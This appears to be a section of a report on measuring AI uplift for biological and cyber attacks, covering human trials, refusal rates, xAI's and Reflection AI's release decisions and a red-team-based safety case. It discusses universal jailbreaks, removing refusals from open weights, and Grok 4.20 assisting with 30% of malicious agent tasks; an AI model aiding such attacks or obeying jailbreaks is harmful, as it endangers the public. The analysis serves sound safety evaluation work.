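Researchers can't let volunteers carry out an attack, so the early trials had them write plans or answer questions, and experts graded the results. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, published one of the first trials, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own trials that year, and Anthropic ran another in 2025. The table draws partly on Gupta and colleagues' survey of such trials.

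| Trial | Participants | Task | Model | Refusals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | Chatbots from summer 2023 | On | No significant difference in how workable the plans were |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Work out how to create a biological threat | GPT-4 | Reduced in a research version | At most a mild improvement, not significant |
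| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed weapons-related tasks | Claude 3 | On in one version, off in another | No significant uplift |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 to 10 per group | Plan how to acquire a biological weapon | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Off | Scores 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Sonnet 4 |

In the RAND, OpenAI and 2025 Anthropic trials, the control group had the internet, and the other group had the internet and a model.

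The three trials from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest, because the models they tested are far weaker than current ones. RAND's teams also encountered refusals, so the result can't show whether the model lacked useful knowledge or withheld it. In OpenAI's trial, the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students. These gains are small and uncertain, but they don't fit the common assumption that novices always benefit the most.

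Anthropic's 2025 trial gave participants up to two days. According to *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's comparison of AI companies, Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their work. Anthropic reported that people with Claude also made far fewer critical errors. It attributes the difference from RAND's result to better models. That explanation is plausible, but with 8 to 10 people in a group, one or two unusually able participants could have shifted the average considerably.

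A score 2.53 times as high doesn't mean a plan is 2.53 times as likely to work. Suppose a project has ten essential steps, and novices in one group get 30% of them right while novices in another get 76% right. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all ten right is practically zero in the first group and about 6% (0.76¹⁰) in the second. If both groups always get the same step wrong, the chance is zero in both.

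Anthropic has since run trials with experts. In a virology trial of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level participants with the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial reported with Claude Mythos Preview, 33 PhD-level biologists made plans for catastrophic biological scenarios. The average score was 0.64 out of 1 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, but the graders judged none of the plans fully viable. Both tasks were again on paper. Anthropic judged that the later Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

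### Amazon's threshold framework

Planning trials are hard to compare because each team decides who counts as a novice and how much improvement matters. Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, set both criteria in advance and used them to test a pre-release model in a trial with 527 participants. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, each participant played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. The nuclear participants played a smuggler with $75,000 trying to obtain and move material for a weapon.

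The trial had three groups in each domain:

- The control group wrote a plan using only the internet.
- The treatment group wrote a plan with the model.
- The crossover group wrote a plan without the model, then came back on another day and revised it with the model.

What the paper calls generative uplift is the model's help in making a plan from scratch, measured by comparing the treatment group's plans with those the other two groups wrote without the model. Revisionist uplift is measured by comparing the crossover group's revised plans with its original ones. Experts who didn't know which plans had involved the model scored each stage of a plan on criteria including accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. Uplift counted as material only if the average score on a criterion rose significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale (1 point on a scale from 0 to 10), in both comparisons.

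| Domain | Material uplift | Instruction that experts rated expert-level or better | Estimated chance of carrying out the plan | Threshold from past cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The chemical and radiological results show why good instruction and uplift need separate tests. The model's instruction was expert-level about equally often in both domains, but it materially improved only the radiological plans. Perhaps people could already find adequate chemical information online, though the trial can't confirm this.

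The last two columns are much weaker evidence. Carrying out the plan means delivering the weapon or, in the nuclear scenario, the material. The threshold is the share of known plots that got that far, which was 3 out of 42 for radiological weapons. If past plotters in a domain usually failed, the threshold is low and a mediocre plan can pass it. These estimates also cover only plans that participants wrote or revised with the model, so they don't show how much the model contributed.

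The revisionist comparison also has a flaw, because some of the improvement could have come from extra time. The crossover group had the model on the second day, but it also had four more hours, and nobody revised a plan without the model. Requiring uplift in new plans as well guards against this, since the treatment group had no extra time. Because the rule is strict, a "no" in the table doesn't prove that the model had no effect. Chemical plans, for example, improved on some operational measures when participants revised them with the model, but not enough to meet both requirements.

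### Tasks on a computer

Tests with known answers don't require experts to guess whether a plan would work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no biology experience problems from eight such tests. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. Participants could use either the internet alone or the internet and several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, with the usual safeguards on.

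Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, a large improvement that made it roughly three and a half times as high. The headline figure, that people with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test described in the previous section, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them, while experts without AI scored 31.0%.

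Novices showed no uplift on one test, a long virology design problem, scoring 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. The researchers had given both groups the scientific paper that explained the method, and they suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may come from finding and selecting information. But the researchers also accidentally left out part of the test's instructions, and the models refused some requests, either of which could have affected the result.

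Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, assisted novices scored 25.3% and the models alone scored 49.2%. People sometimes ignored good advice or asked poor questions, so uplift depends on the user's skill as well as the model's capability.

The study has some weaknesses. Ten participants from outside science and engineering completed many of the written tasks, and they switched between the two conditions in a fixed order, not a random one. Some participants had experience testing language models, which a typical novice would lack. These problems make the exact ratio uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain improvements as large as those on the two virology tests.

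### Laboratory work

In a 2024 trial by Anthropic, eight participants did basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and others with only the internet. The trial found no uplift, but both groups did surprisingly well, which may have left little room for Claude to help.

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory to insert a gene into bacteria and get them to produce a harmless protein. None of the ten had done this kind of work before. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people with the model succeeded, compared with one without it. If the model had made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the model would still have happened about 26% of the time. The researchers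 also helped people who got stuck, which probably reduced the difference between the groups. The researchers don't report whether o1 refused any requests, though there was little reason for it to refuse this task.

The paper's figures for the second attempt are inconsistent. It reports that one more person in the control group succeeded, which would make two, but gives the total as three of five. Even the first-attempt results are too few to establish uplift, and the researchers present the study mainly as a trial run.

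Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which supplies to use. The control group had the internet, and the other group also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off.

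The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). The 95% interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three quarters and also with models more than doubling it.

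Other results suggested some uplift. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. People with models also finished this task about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the data, the team combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is reasonable evidence of a modest benefit, but not proof.

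A modest benefit per task could compound over a long project, but Hong and colleagues' trial shows no sign of this. If the model multiplied someone's chance of success at each of three tasks by 1.42, it would multiply their chance of completing all three by 1.42³, or about 2.9. The trial's estimate for the three core tasks together is 1.32.

### Why the laboratory results are weaker

Zhang and colleagues found a large effect with mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues found a small, uncertain one with much the same models. In their review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares conclude that AI mainly helps with digital tasks. They also warn against comparing the estimates directly, because the studies measure different things. The participants differed too, and one main figure is an odds ratio while the other is a ratio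 of success rates.

The gap still looks real after allowing for that. If baseline accuracy is 5%, Zhang and colleagues' interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a success rate about 2.4 to 5.3 times as high, which barely overlaps with the laboratory estimate of 0.74 to 2.62.

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, and some of Hong and colleagues' evidence supports it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because videos show how to do something. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

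But more than half of the control group managed to grow the cells, a task that experts had expected novices to find hard because it depends on hands-on skill. DNA assembly was much harder. Participants had to analyse sequences and choose the right fragments and supplies, and the models often gave wrong answers. Better models could correct the part of the failure that came from poor information. The best models in the ABC-Bench tests have since achieved near-perfect scores on a related DNA design task, so the laboratory gap may shrink even if models never get better at teaching manual skills.

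### How many people a trial needs

A trial can easily miss a real effect if few people succeed in either group. Suppose the true success rates are p₁ without the model and p₂ with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, each group needs about

**n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²**

people. For a doubling from Hong and colleagues' 6.6% to 13.2%, this gives

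**7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 320**

or about four times as many as they had. They used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement and needs about 250 people per group, still more than three times as many. By their own calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it would have missed such an effect about two times out of three.

Based on pilot work, the team had expected the core tasks to be much easier, with 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group completing them. A trial with 75 people per group would have been large enough to detect that difference. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed separately also predicted far more successes than the trial produced.

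Researchers can gain statistical power by choosing easier tasks. Detecting a doubling in the success rate from 25% to 50% takes only about 55 people per group. But a task that a quarter of untrained people can complete is less like making a biological weapon, and if the task is too easy, participants don't need the model to complete it, as happened in Anthropic's small trial.

### Why a null result doesn't show safety

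A finding of "no significant difference" in these trials does not show that AI doesn't help, though summaries often report it that way. The trials have low power, and an uplift far too small for any trial to detect could still lead to a catastrophe. In the invented example in the first section, an uplift of 0.1 percentage points among novices added 200 expected deaths a year. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 6.7% would take nearly a million people per group.

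Averages can also hide a large effect on a few people. If a model made no difference to 99 people in 100 but took the remaining person from certain failure to certain success, average uplift would be 1 percentage point. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 7.6% would take more than 10,000 people per group. A real attacker could be one of the few with enough talent and patience to make good use of the model, although most attackers would presumably be closer to average.

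Null results can still show that very large effects are unlikely. Righetti, a senior author on the laboratory trial, assumed in his risk estimate that a hypothetical AI coach would raise the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus from 1% to 11%. The laboratory results are strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not give novices an elevenfold improvement on the tasks tested. They are much weaker evidence about a 50% improvement or a doubling, and weaker still about later models.

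### Trials with refusals on and off

A trial with the safeguards on measures how much the deployed system helps people who don't bypass them, while a trial with the safeguards off measures how much people could gain if the safeguards failed. Researchers need both trials, along with a group that has no model, to find out how much uplift the safeguards prevent.

Suppose 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, 13% with the released model, and 25% with a helpful-only version. The model's uplift is 15 percentage points without safeguards and 3 points with them. Safeguards therefore withhold

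**15 − 3 = 12 percentage points**

from people who don't try to bypass them. If the trial had included only the released model, the 3-point result could have meant either that the model knew little or that it refused a lot. If it had included only the helpful-only version, the result would have shown nothing about whether the safeguards work.

The result of a trial run with safeguards on already combines u, the uplift, with g, the chance of getting help. Multiplying that result by g again would count refusals twice and understate the risk.

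The published trials rarely allow this comparison. Anthropic's 2024 expert trial included both an ordinary and a helpful-only version of Claude 3, but with 30 participants and a weak model, it had little chance of detecting what refusals withheld. Amazon came closer. After the radiological result, it trained the model on examples that targeted the problem, updated its content filter, and repeated the test using the same framework. The new version no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is encouraging evidence that safeguards can reduce what ordinary users get from a model, and it is better evidence about risk than a change in the refusal rate would be, but it doesn't show how much a person with a jailbreak would get. Amazon also doesn't report how often the original model refused, so the first test may already include part of the safeguards' effect.

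In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices gained a great deal from models even with the safeguards on. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign of trouble with the safeguards. The researchers conclude that safeguards hardly hinder dangerous use, which goes further than their evidence. They looked for signs of difficulty in what participants wrote, so someone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no trouble. The tasks were also dual-use research problems, many of which a model may be right to answer. The study is good evidence that mid-2025 safeguards let through a lot of useful biology, but weaker evidence about openly dangerous requests.

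Zhang and colleagues also suggest that plausible but wrong answers may hinder misuse more than refusals do, because a person who sees a refusal knows to look elsewhere. They based this on how people behaved in the study and did not test it in a separate trial. Such answers would also mislead legitimate researchers, who might waste months on them or hurt someone.

Trials with and without safeguards can also test different models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Claude Fable 5 passes dual-use requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Claude Opus 5. A trial of Fable 5 on these topics with safeguards on would therefore mostly measure uplift from Opus 5.

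### Cyber uplift

Cyber trials should be easier to run than biology trials because volunteers can attack a simulated network without endangering anyone, and a computer can record whether they got in. Much of the research on people, however, concerns learning and teamwork. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026) describes one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used a set of AI agents on puzzles from a national security competition. A case study can show how a beginner works with the tools, but not what the student would have achieved without them.

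*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a larger event, a 24-hour hacking competition at a university in which participants could use an AI assistant. The researchers also had AI agents attempt the same challenges on their own. Comparing the agents with the human teams shows whether people still contribute anything. To measure uplift, researchers would also need a comparison group of similar people working without AI.

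If an AI agent can complete a simulated attack by itself, a novice who can install and start it may succeed nearly as often as the agent does. The agent's success rate is then a rough estimate of the novice's, and a trial with people is most useful for measuring how often novices fail to set the agent up and how much a skilled person can improve on its results. Test scores are a poorer substitute for a trial when a chatbot only writes advice, such as on cell culture, because the user still has to do the work.

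### Who and what the trials leave out

Even the largest laboratory trial used models that are now old. Hong and colleagues ran it from June to August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 only in the final weeks. Repeating the trial would take eight weeks of laboratory time plus recruitment, whereas repeating a planning trial takes days. Reflection AI is in the early stages of laboratory trials with more capable models.

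None of the laboratory trials described here tested experts. A model may remove the one obstacle an expert can't overcome alone, or it may add almost nothing. Planning trials suggest that experts gain from current models, but no laboratory trial yet supports Righetti's assumption that an AI coach could double the share of relevant PhDs able to make a virus.

Every trial also uses a substitute for the real task, which can make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory, supplies and separate tasks, while a real attacker would have to obtain everything and complete the whole project. But the participants could work only in four-hour sessions, weren't allowed to study at home and had no strong personal reason to succeed, whereas an attacker might keep trying for a year.

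Developers ran many of the planning trials themselves, and they may benefit from a null result or from finding a risk they can claim to have controlled. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute credited only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic, with a human uplift trial, though its list omits the one OpenAI published in 2024. Companies can also choose which trials to publish, so the published results may not be typical.

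Hong and colleagues worked outside the AI companies, though the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly funded their work. They registered the main measure before the trial began, kept assessors from knowing who had used a model, and published their analysis code. After the trial, they lowered the standard for success in the virus task, but they did not yet know which group each participant was in, so they could not have chosen the change to favour either group.

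## Combining refusal, capability and uplift evidence in release decisions

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that twelve AI developers have published safety policies that all include capability thresholds and measures to limit misuse of deployed models. A threshold determines when safeguards have to improve but not how good they have to be, so the developer still has to weigh refusal rates, capability scores and uplift results against one another.

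Two companies have done this in nearly opposite ways. xAI, which makes Grok, set a limit on how often its models could answer restricted questions. Reflection AI released a model that answers more than a third of the most dangerous questions in BioTIER, because it judged that the model added almost nothing to what other open models already offer.

### xAI's limit of one answer in twenty

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated on 30 December, made the answer rate a condition of release. The company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, on a private test set that it had built with SecureBio, the organisation behind BioTIER. The restricted subjects were steps that xAI considered critical to making a weapon, such as getting around controls on supplies. Filters watched conversations for these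 subjects and returned a short refusal. The company allowed exceptions for vetted users and for information that anyone could easily find online.

The rule is easy to apply before release, and a model that fails it clearly has weak safeguards. But the rule ignores how much the answers would help. Suppose a 5% answer rate really did mean that g, the chance of getting help, was 0.05. A model with an uplift of 0.2 percentage points would add 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 points to each attempt. A model with an uplift of 4 points would add 0.2 points, twenty times as much, even though both models would be at the same limit.

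xAI did use capability evidence elsewhere in the framework. It set no answer rate for cyberattacks and relied on ordinary refusal training, because outside tests had found its models less able than a human professional. That is a reasonable way to decide where strong safeguards are needed, provided the company repeats the tests for each new model.

### Grok 4.20's paired scores

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) came out in April, while the 1-in-20 rule was in force. It reports both how often the model complied with harmful requests and how much it knew before safeguards.

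| Test | Grok 4.20 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chat requests answered | 0.00 | – |
| The same, with user jailbreaks | 0.01 (0.02 in multi-agent mode) | – |
| Harmful agent tasks carried out (AgentHarm) | 0.30 | – |
| Cooperation with misuse in an automated chat audit | 0.14 | – |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| WMDP, biology | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 0.90 | 0.43 |

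Publishing refusal and capability scores together is good practice because the virology result shows how much the safeguards have to withhold. xAI concluded that, with safeguards, Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier generations. Its virology score gives this conclusion some support, since Grok 4 had scored 0.55.

However, the 0.00 comes from several thousand requests, in six languages, that break xAI's general safety policy, not from the restricted biology and chemistry queries to which the 1-in-20 rule applied. For those subjects, xAI reports only that its input filter refuses "almost all direct requests", so the card doesn't show whether Grok 4.20 met the company's own criterion.

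Outside tests give some reason for doubt. When Marshall and colleagues ran BioTIER, Grok 4.20 answered 19.8% of the hazardous prompts in the first round and 32.0% in the second, or about four and six times xAI's limit. This doesn't prove that the model failed xAI's test, because BioTIER includes dual-use research questions that xAI may not restrict, and the filters on a developer's API can differ from those in a consumer app. But Weidener and colleagues found that Grok 4.20 refused every request that stated a harmful aim and only 81.7% of the dual-use requests, a pattern that would explain the gap. xAI says it trains the model to refuse requests with a clear intent to break the law. A test set full of such requests would produce a score near zero even if the model answered many dangerous questions from people who didn't state their aims.

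The jailbreak figures are averages too. If a tester tries 100 jailbreak templates equally often, and one works every time while the other 99 always fail, the answer rate is 0.01. An attacker would use the one that works. xAI gives no results for individual templates, so a rate of 0.01 could reflect occasional failures to refuse or a universal jailbreak.

Grok 4.20 was also much easier to misuse as an agent, completing or assisting with 30% of openly malicious tasks without any jailbreak. In the automated audit, a system prompt that encouraged misuse raised its cooperation on agent tasks from 0.18 to 0.32. xAI says this happened because the model got better at following system prompts in general. A developer who looked only at the chat refusals would miss both results.

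### Stein-Perlman's objections

In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Zach Stein-Perlman criticised the August 2025 version of the framework, which had the same 1-in-20 rule. He pointed out that xAI hadn't specified whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. He also argued that we can learn little about real users, who adapt, from a low answer rate on a fixed set of questions, and that a person with a universal jailbreak can use it every time, even if the system resists many other attacks. He thought xAI should have had a red team attack the safeguards and should have planned to find and fix new jailbreaks quickly.

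xAI had reported that Grok 4 answered 0% or 1% of harmful queries, but about a week later the model still complied when Stein-Perlman asked it openly how to make a nerve agent. It had stopped complying by the time he published. One informal test can't establish an answer rate, but a model that almost never answers harmful queries should refuse such an obvious one. Stein-Perlman suspected that xAI's test set was unrealistic, perhaps because its queries stated a wish to do harm.

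His objections mostly still applied in December, because xAI had kept the wording of the rule. The Grok 4.20 card addresses a few of them. It includes jailbreak results, and xAI let outside evaluators attack an early version, with a focus on catastrophic risk. But the jailbreaks were fixed single-message templates, and the card doesn't report what the outside evaluators found.

xAI's case rests on having several layers of protection. If refusal training lets through 20% of hazardous requests and a separate filter misses 10% of those, the user gets an answer only

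**0.20 × 0.10 = 2%**

of the time. Layers therefore make a large difference against direct questions. They do less against an attacker who disguises a request so well that neither the model nor the filter recognises it, because the two failures then happen together. FAR.AI's estimate that a universal jailbreak for the later Grok 4.5 would cost $58 suggests that xAI had not solved this problem by July 2026.

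Stein-Perlman discusses the problem in an appendix and doesn't consider it the most important one. He thinks misuse through a company's own service is a relatively small risk, partly because a model adds danger only if it helps attackers more than open or poorly guarded models do. He also expects everyone to notice serious misuse before it becomes catastrophic, at which point companies could stop offering the models widely. That expectation is plausible for cybercrime, where small attacks come before large ones, but less reassuring for biology, where the first successful attack could cause an epidemic.

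### The framework without the number

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, no longer gives the 1-in-20 limit in its main text. xAI now says it will estimate the probability and severity of each risk, compare the result with risk tiers, add a safety margin and reach an overall judgement. Uplift studies appear among the evidence it may use, alongside capability tests, red-teaming and monitoring after release. The section on accepting risk doesn't say what the tiers are or how large the margin should be.

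xAI has also changed its approach to cyber. In December it relied on basic refusals. By June it accepted that leading models can give attackers meaningful uplift, and it listed filters and monitoring among its defences.

In principle the new framework is better, because it allows for differences in uplift that the old rule ignored, but it is harder to check. An outsider with access to the test set could have shown that a model failed the old rule, whereas xAI could now accept an answer rate of 3% or 30% and describe either decision as an overall judgement. Before xAI made the change, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found this problem across twelve developers, whose commitments were often too vague for anyone to predict a decision or determine whether a company had kept its word. A company that adopted every leading practice then in use among its peers would have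 scored 54% in that evaluation, three times the median.

xAI could have kept the number as a minimum requirement and added the wider assessment to it. A model would then have to pass a test that outsiders understand, and passing would not be enough by itself.

### Why Reflection AI rated Beam "Limited"

Beam is Reflection AI's first open-weight model. FutureSearch reports that Beam came out on 16 October 2026 and ranked tenth among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index, which measures general capability.

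Beam refused 62.9% of BioTIER's 249 catastrophe-related prompts, so it answered about 92 of them on average. Under xAI's old rule, that answer rate would have been more than seven times the limit. Reflection AI nevertheless rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", meaning that any added risk over comparable open-weight models is immaterial. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a coding model, whose weights Meta released after concluding that it posed no frontier risks beyond those already present in the AI ecosystem.

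Reflection's argument and the release decision both depend on how capable Beam is compared with its rivals, not on its refusal rate. If Beam can't help an attacker more than models that are already free to download, it adds nothing to what the attacker can already do, even if it answers every question. If it could help much more, a 62.9% refusal rate would offer little protection, because people can remove refusals from an open-weight model.

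The capability results mostly support Reflection, since an attacker who wanted the most capable open model would usually choose one other than Beam. Among 13 open-weight models, Beam came eighth on two of the four biology knowledge tests and tied for third on virology troubleshooting. It came first on the human pathogen test, but only 0.3 percentage points ahead of GLM-5.2. It came eleventh on the two agent tasks.

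Rankings can still miss what a model adds to the others. Two models that each answer 60% of the questions correctly may get different questions right, and someone who uses both would then do better than with either alone. A more direct test of marginal risk would count the questions that Beam answers correctly and every other open model gets wrong. Beam could also let an attacker make more attempts for the same money, since Reflection says it needs a quarter to a third of the computation that many models of its class need to run. The safety assessment doesn't examine whether this makes misuse easier.

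### The Beam uplift trial

Reflection also ran a small trial, for which an outside firm recruited 20 participants with no more than an undergraduate education and no background in science or engineering. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which model they had. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus, using only the model for help. An expert graded the plans against 14 criteria.

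| Result | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the Kimi mean would be about 1.1. Only three of the 20 participants scored above zero. If both models were equally helpful, there would still be a 50% chance that at least two of those three were in the Kimi group.

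Reflection AI acknowledges that the trial was too small for statistical significance and treats it as one piece of evidence. But it concludes that neither model offers material biological uplift to novices, which the trial can't establish. The trial had no group without AI, so it didn't measure uplift over ordinary tools. The task was also so hard that nearly everyone scored zero, which would make a difference between the models hard to detect. Even if none of ten people produces a good plan, up to about 26% of similar people could still be capable of producing one (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). And one participant's score of 56 may be the most important result, since a catastrophe needs only one person who makes unusually good use of a model.

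Refusals also complicate the comparison between the models, because Beam refuses hazardous biology questions much more often than Kimi K3 does. If Beam's users scored lower because the released version refused to help them, a person with a copy altered to remove the refusals would get more help. The safety evaluation describes no test of Beam with its refusals trained away, though OpenAI ran that kind of test on gpt-oss-120b before release.

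Reflection commissioned the security company Gray Swan to attack the unaltered model, using an automated attacker that made up to 200 attempts at each of 50 biology scenarios. Few attempts succeeded, and the attacker succeeded at least once in fewer than half of the scenarios. The model looks much stricter in this test than in Beam's BioTIER result, mainly because Gray Swan counted an answer only if it earned more than 70% of the points for operational detail, while BioTIER counts any substantive answer. Like the refusal rate, Gray Swan's result applies only to the unaltered model.

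Filtering the training data might have provided more lasting protection. Reflection AI says it removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from Beam's pretraining data and will add filters for specific harms later. The biology scores suggest that much relevant knowledge remained.

Reflection is probably right that Beam added little to the open models available in autumn 2026. That conclusion rests almost entirely on the capability comparison, and a test of a retrained Beam would have made it considerably stronger. The section on open weights describes the separate dispute over whether the existing open models are themselves an acceptable baseline. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness, with a model's tier decided by its demonstrated safety and the risks of its context. Under such a scheme, a developer could, for instance, first offer a model through its own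 service and then publish the weights after outside testers had tried to make it dangerous.

### Building a safety case

If a model would give meaningful uplift without safeguards, its developer has to show that the safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues is written for this situation. It covers misuse by novices of models that the developer runs itself, and its central claim is that the expected harm stays below a stated threshold.

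To measure the effort it takes to get harmful requests answered, experts write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need. Red team members then try to get them answered, and the developer records how many each person has gotten answered after each hour of work. Graders score every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unrestricted model's answer. Partly helpful answers therefore earn partial scores, whereas a refusal rate counts each request as either refused or answered.

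The developer tests bans separately because they would keep interrupting the red team. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts, but each time the system would have banned them, the developer adds time to their score. A second team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. The developer then combines everyone's results into one curve and extends it beyond the number of requests in the test.

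To build an uplift model, the developer estimates a novice's chance of success after a given time, both with no AI model and with an unrestricted one. It then shifts the unrestricted curve by the delay that the red team measured, as in the formula in the first section. The developer also needs an estimate of how long people are willing to keep trying.

Suppose safeguards delay every attacker by two months, mostly spent finding a jailbreak, and that someone with an unrestricted model has a 0.7% chance of success after four months of work. Someone who faces the safeguards then has the same 0.7% chance after six months.

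| How long people keep trying | Share of people | Success with no model | With an unrestricted model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 6 months | 10% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Average | | 0.08% | 0.35% | 0.11% |

The unrestricted model raises the average chance that an attempted attack succeeds by 0.27 percentage points, and the model with safeguards raises it by 0.03. With 100 attempts a year, that is 0.27 extra successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.03 with them. If the developer's limit is 0.05 a year, it can release the model only with these safeguards.

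The red team keeps working after the model is released, searching the internet and black markets for jailbreaks as an attacker would. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that reduces the delay to almost nothing, the estimate returns towards 0.27, and the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues give the developer a month to do this. In their simulation with example values, risk took three months to pass the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices still needed time to finish their projects. They chose the one-month limit arbitrarily and say it would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, a problem they leave open. This limitation is serious for cyberattacks, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke through AISI's hardest simulated network in about 15 hours.

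### Which inputs are judgement

The red-team curve looks precise, but it is only one of several inputs, and experts have to estimate most of the others.

| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year and damage per success | Expert judgement |
| How long people keep trying | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without the model | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success with an unrestricted model, and requests made per day | Expert judgement based on capability tests |
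| Time needed to get past refusals and filters | Red-team measurement, extended by extrapolation |
| Time lost to bans | A separate test, with judgement about illegal methods the testers can't try |
| Acceptable level of risk | The developer's decision |

A change in one judgement can reverse the decision, even if the model, its refusal rate and the red team's results stay the same. Suppose the experts in the example underestimated attackers' patience, and the true shares are 40%, 30% and 30% for one, three and six months. The average chance of success is then 0.15% with no model and 0.24% with safeguards. The uplift triples from 0.03 to 0.09 percentage points, which puts the model over the limit.

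Capability tests and uplift trials can narrow some of these estimates. In April 2026, SecureBio tested pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with the API's biology filters off, and the model beat every expert score on the knowledge tests. That result makes it hard to claim that an unrestricted model would contribute nothing, but experts still have to estimate an attacker's chance of success from it. Laboratory uplift trials give more direct evidence of that chance, but no trial can measure how many people will attempt an attack or how patient they will be.

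The uplift model also makes simplifying assumptions, some of which Clymer and colleagues acknowledge are false. For example, it assumes that the number of attempts stays the same and that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unrestricted model. An attacker who splits a project into harmless-looking questions breaks the second assumption. A developer can allow for this by including such attacks in red-teaming or by choosing cautious values for the model's inputs.

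A developer can also be too cautious. If it assumes the worst at every step, the final estimate may be far too high, and the company may restrict a useful model needlessly or start to ignore the warnings. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain values, but argue that it is still generally better than having none. That seems right as long as the developer publishes the range of results that reasonable inputs produce. A single figure just below the threshold would look more precise than the method allows.

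The method also leaves out trained attackers. To cover them, a developer would need a second set of curves, based on different requests, a more expert red team and a separate estimate of the attackers' patience.

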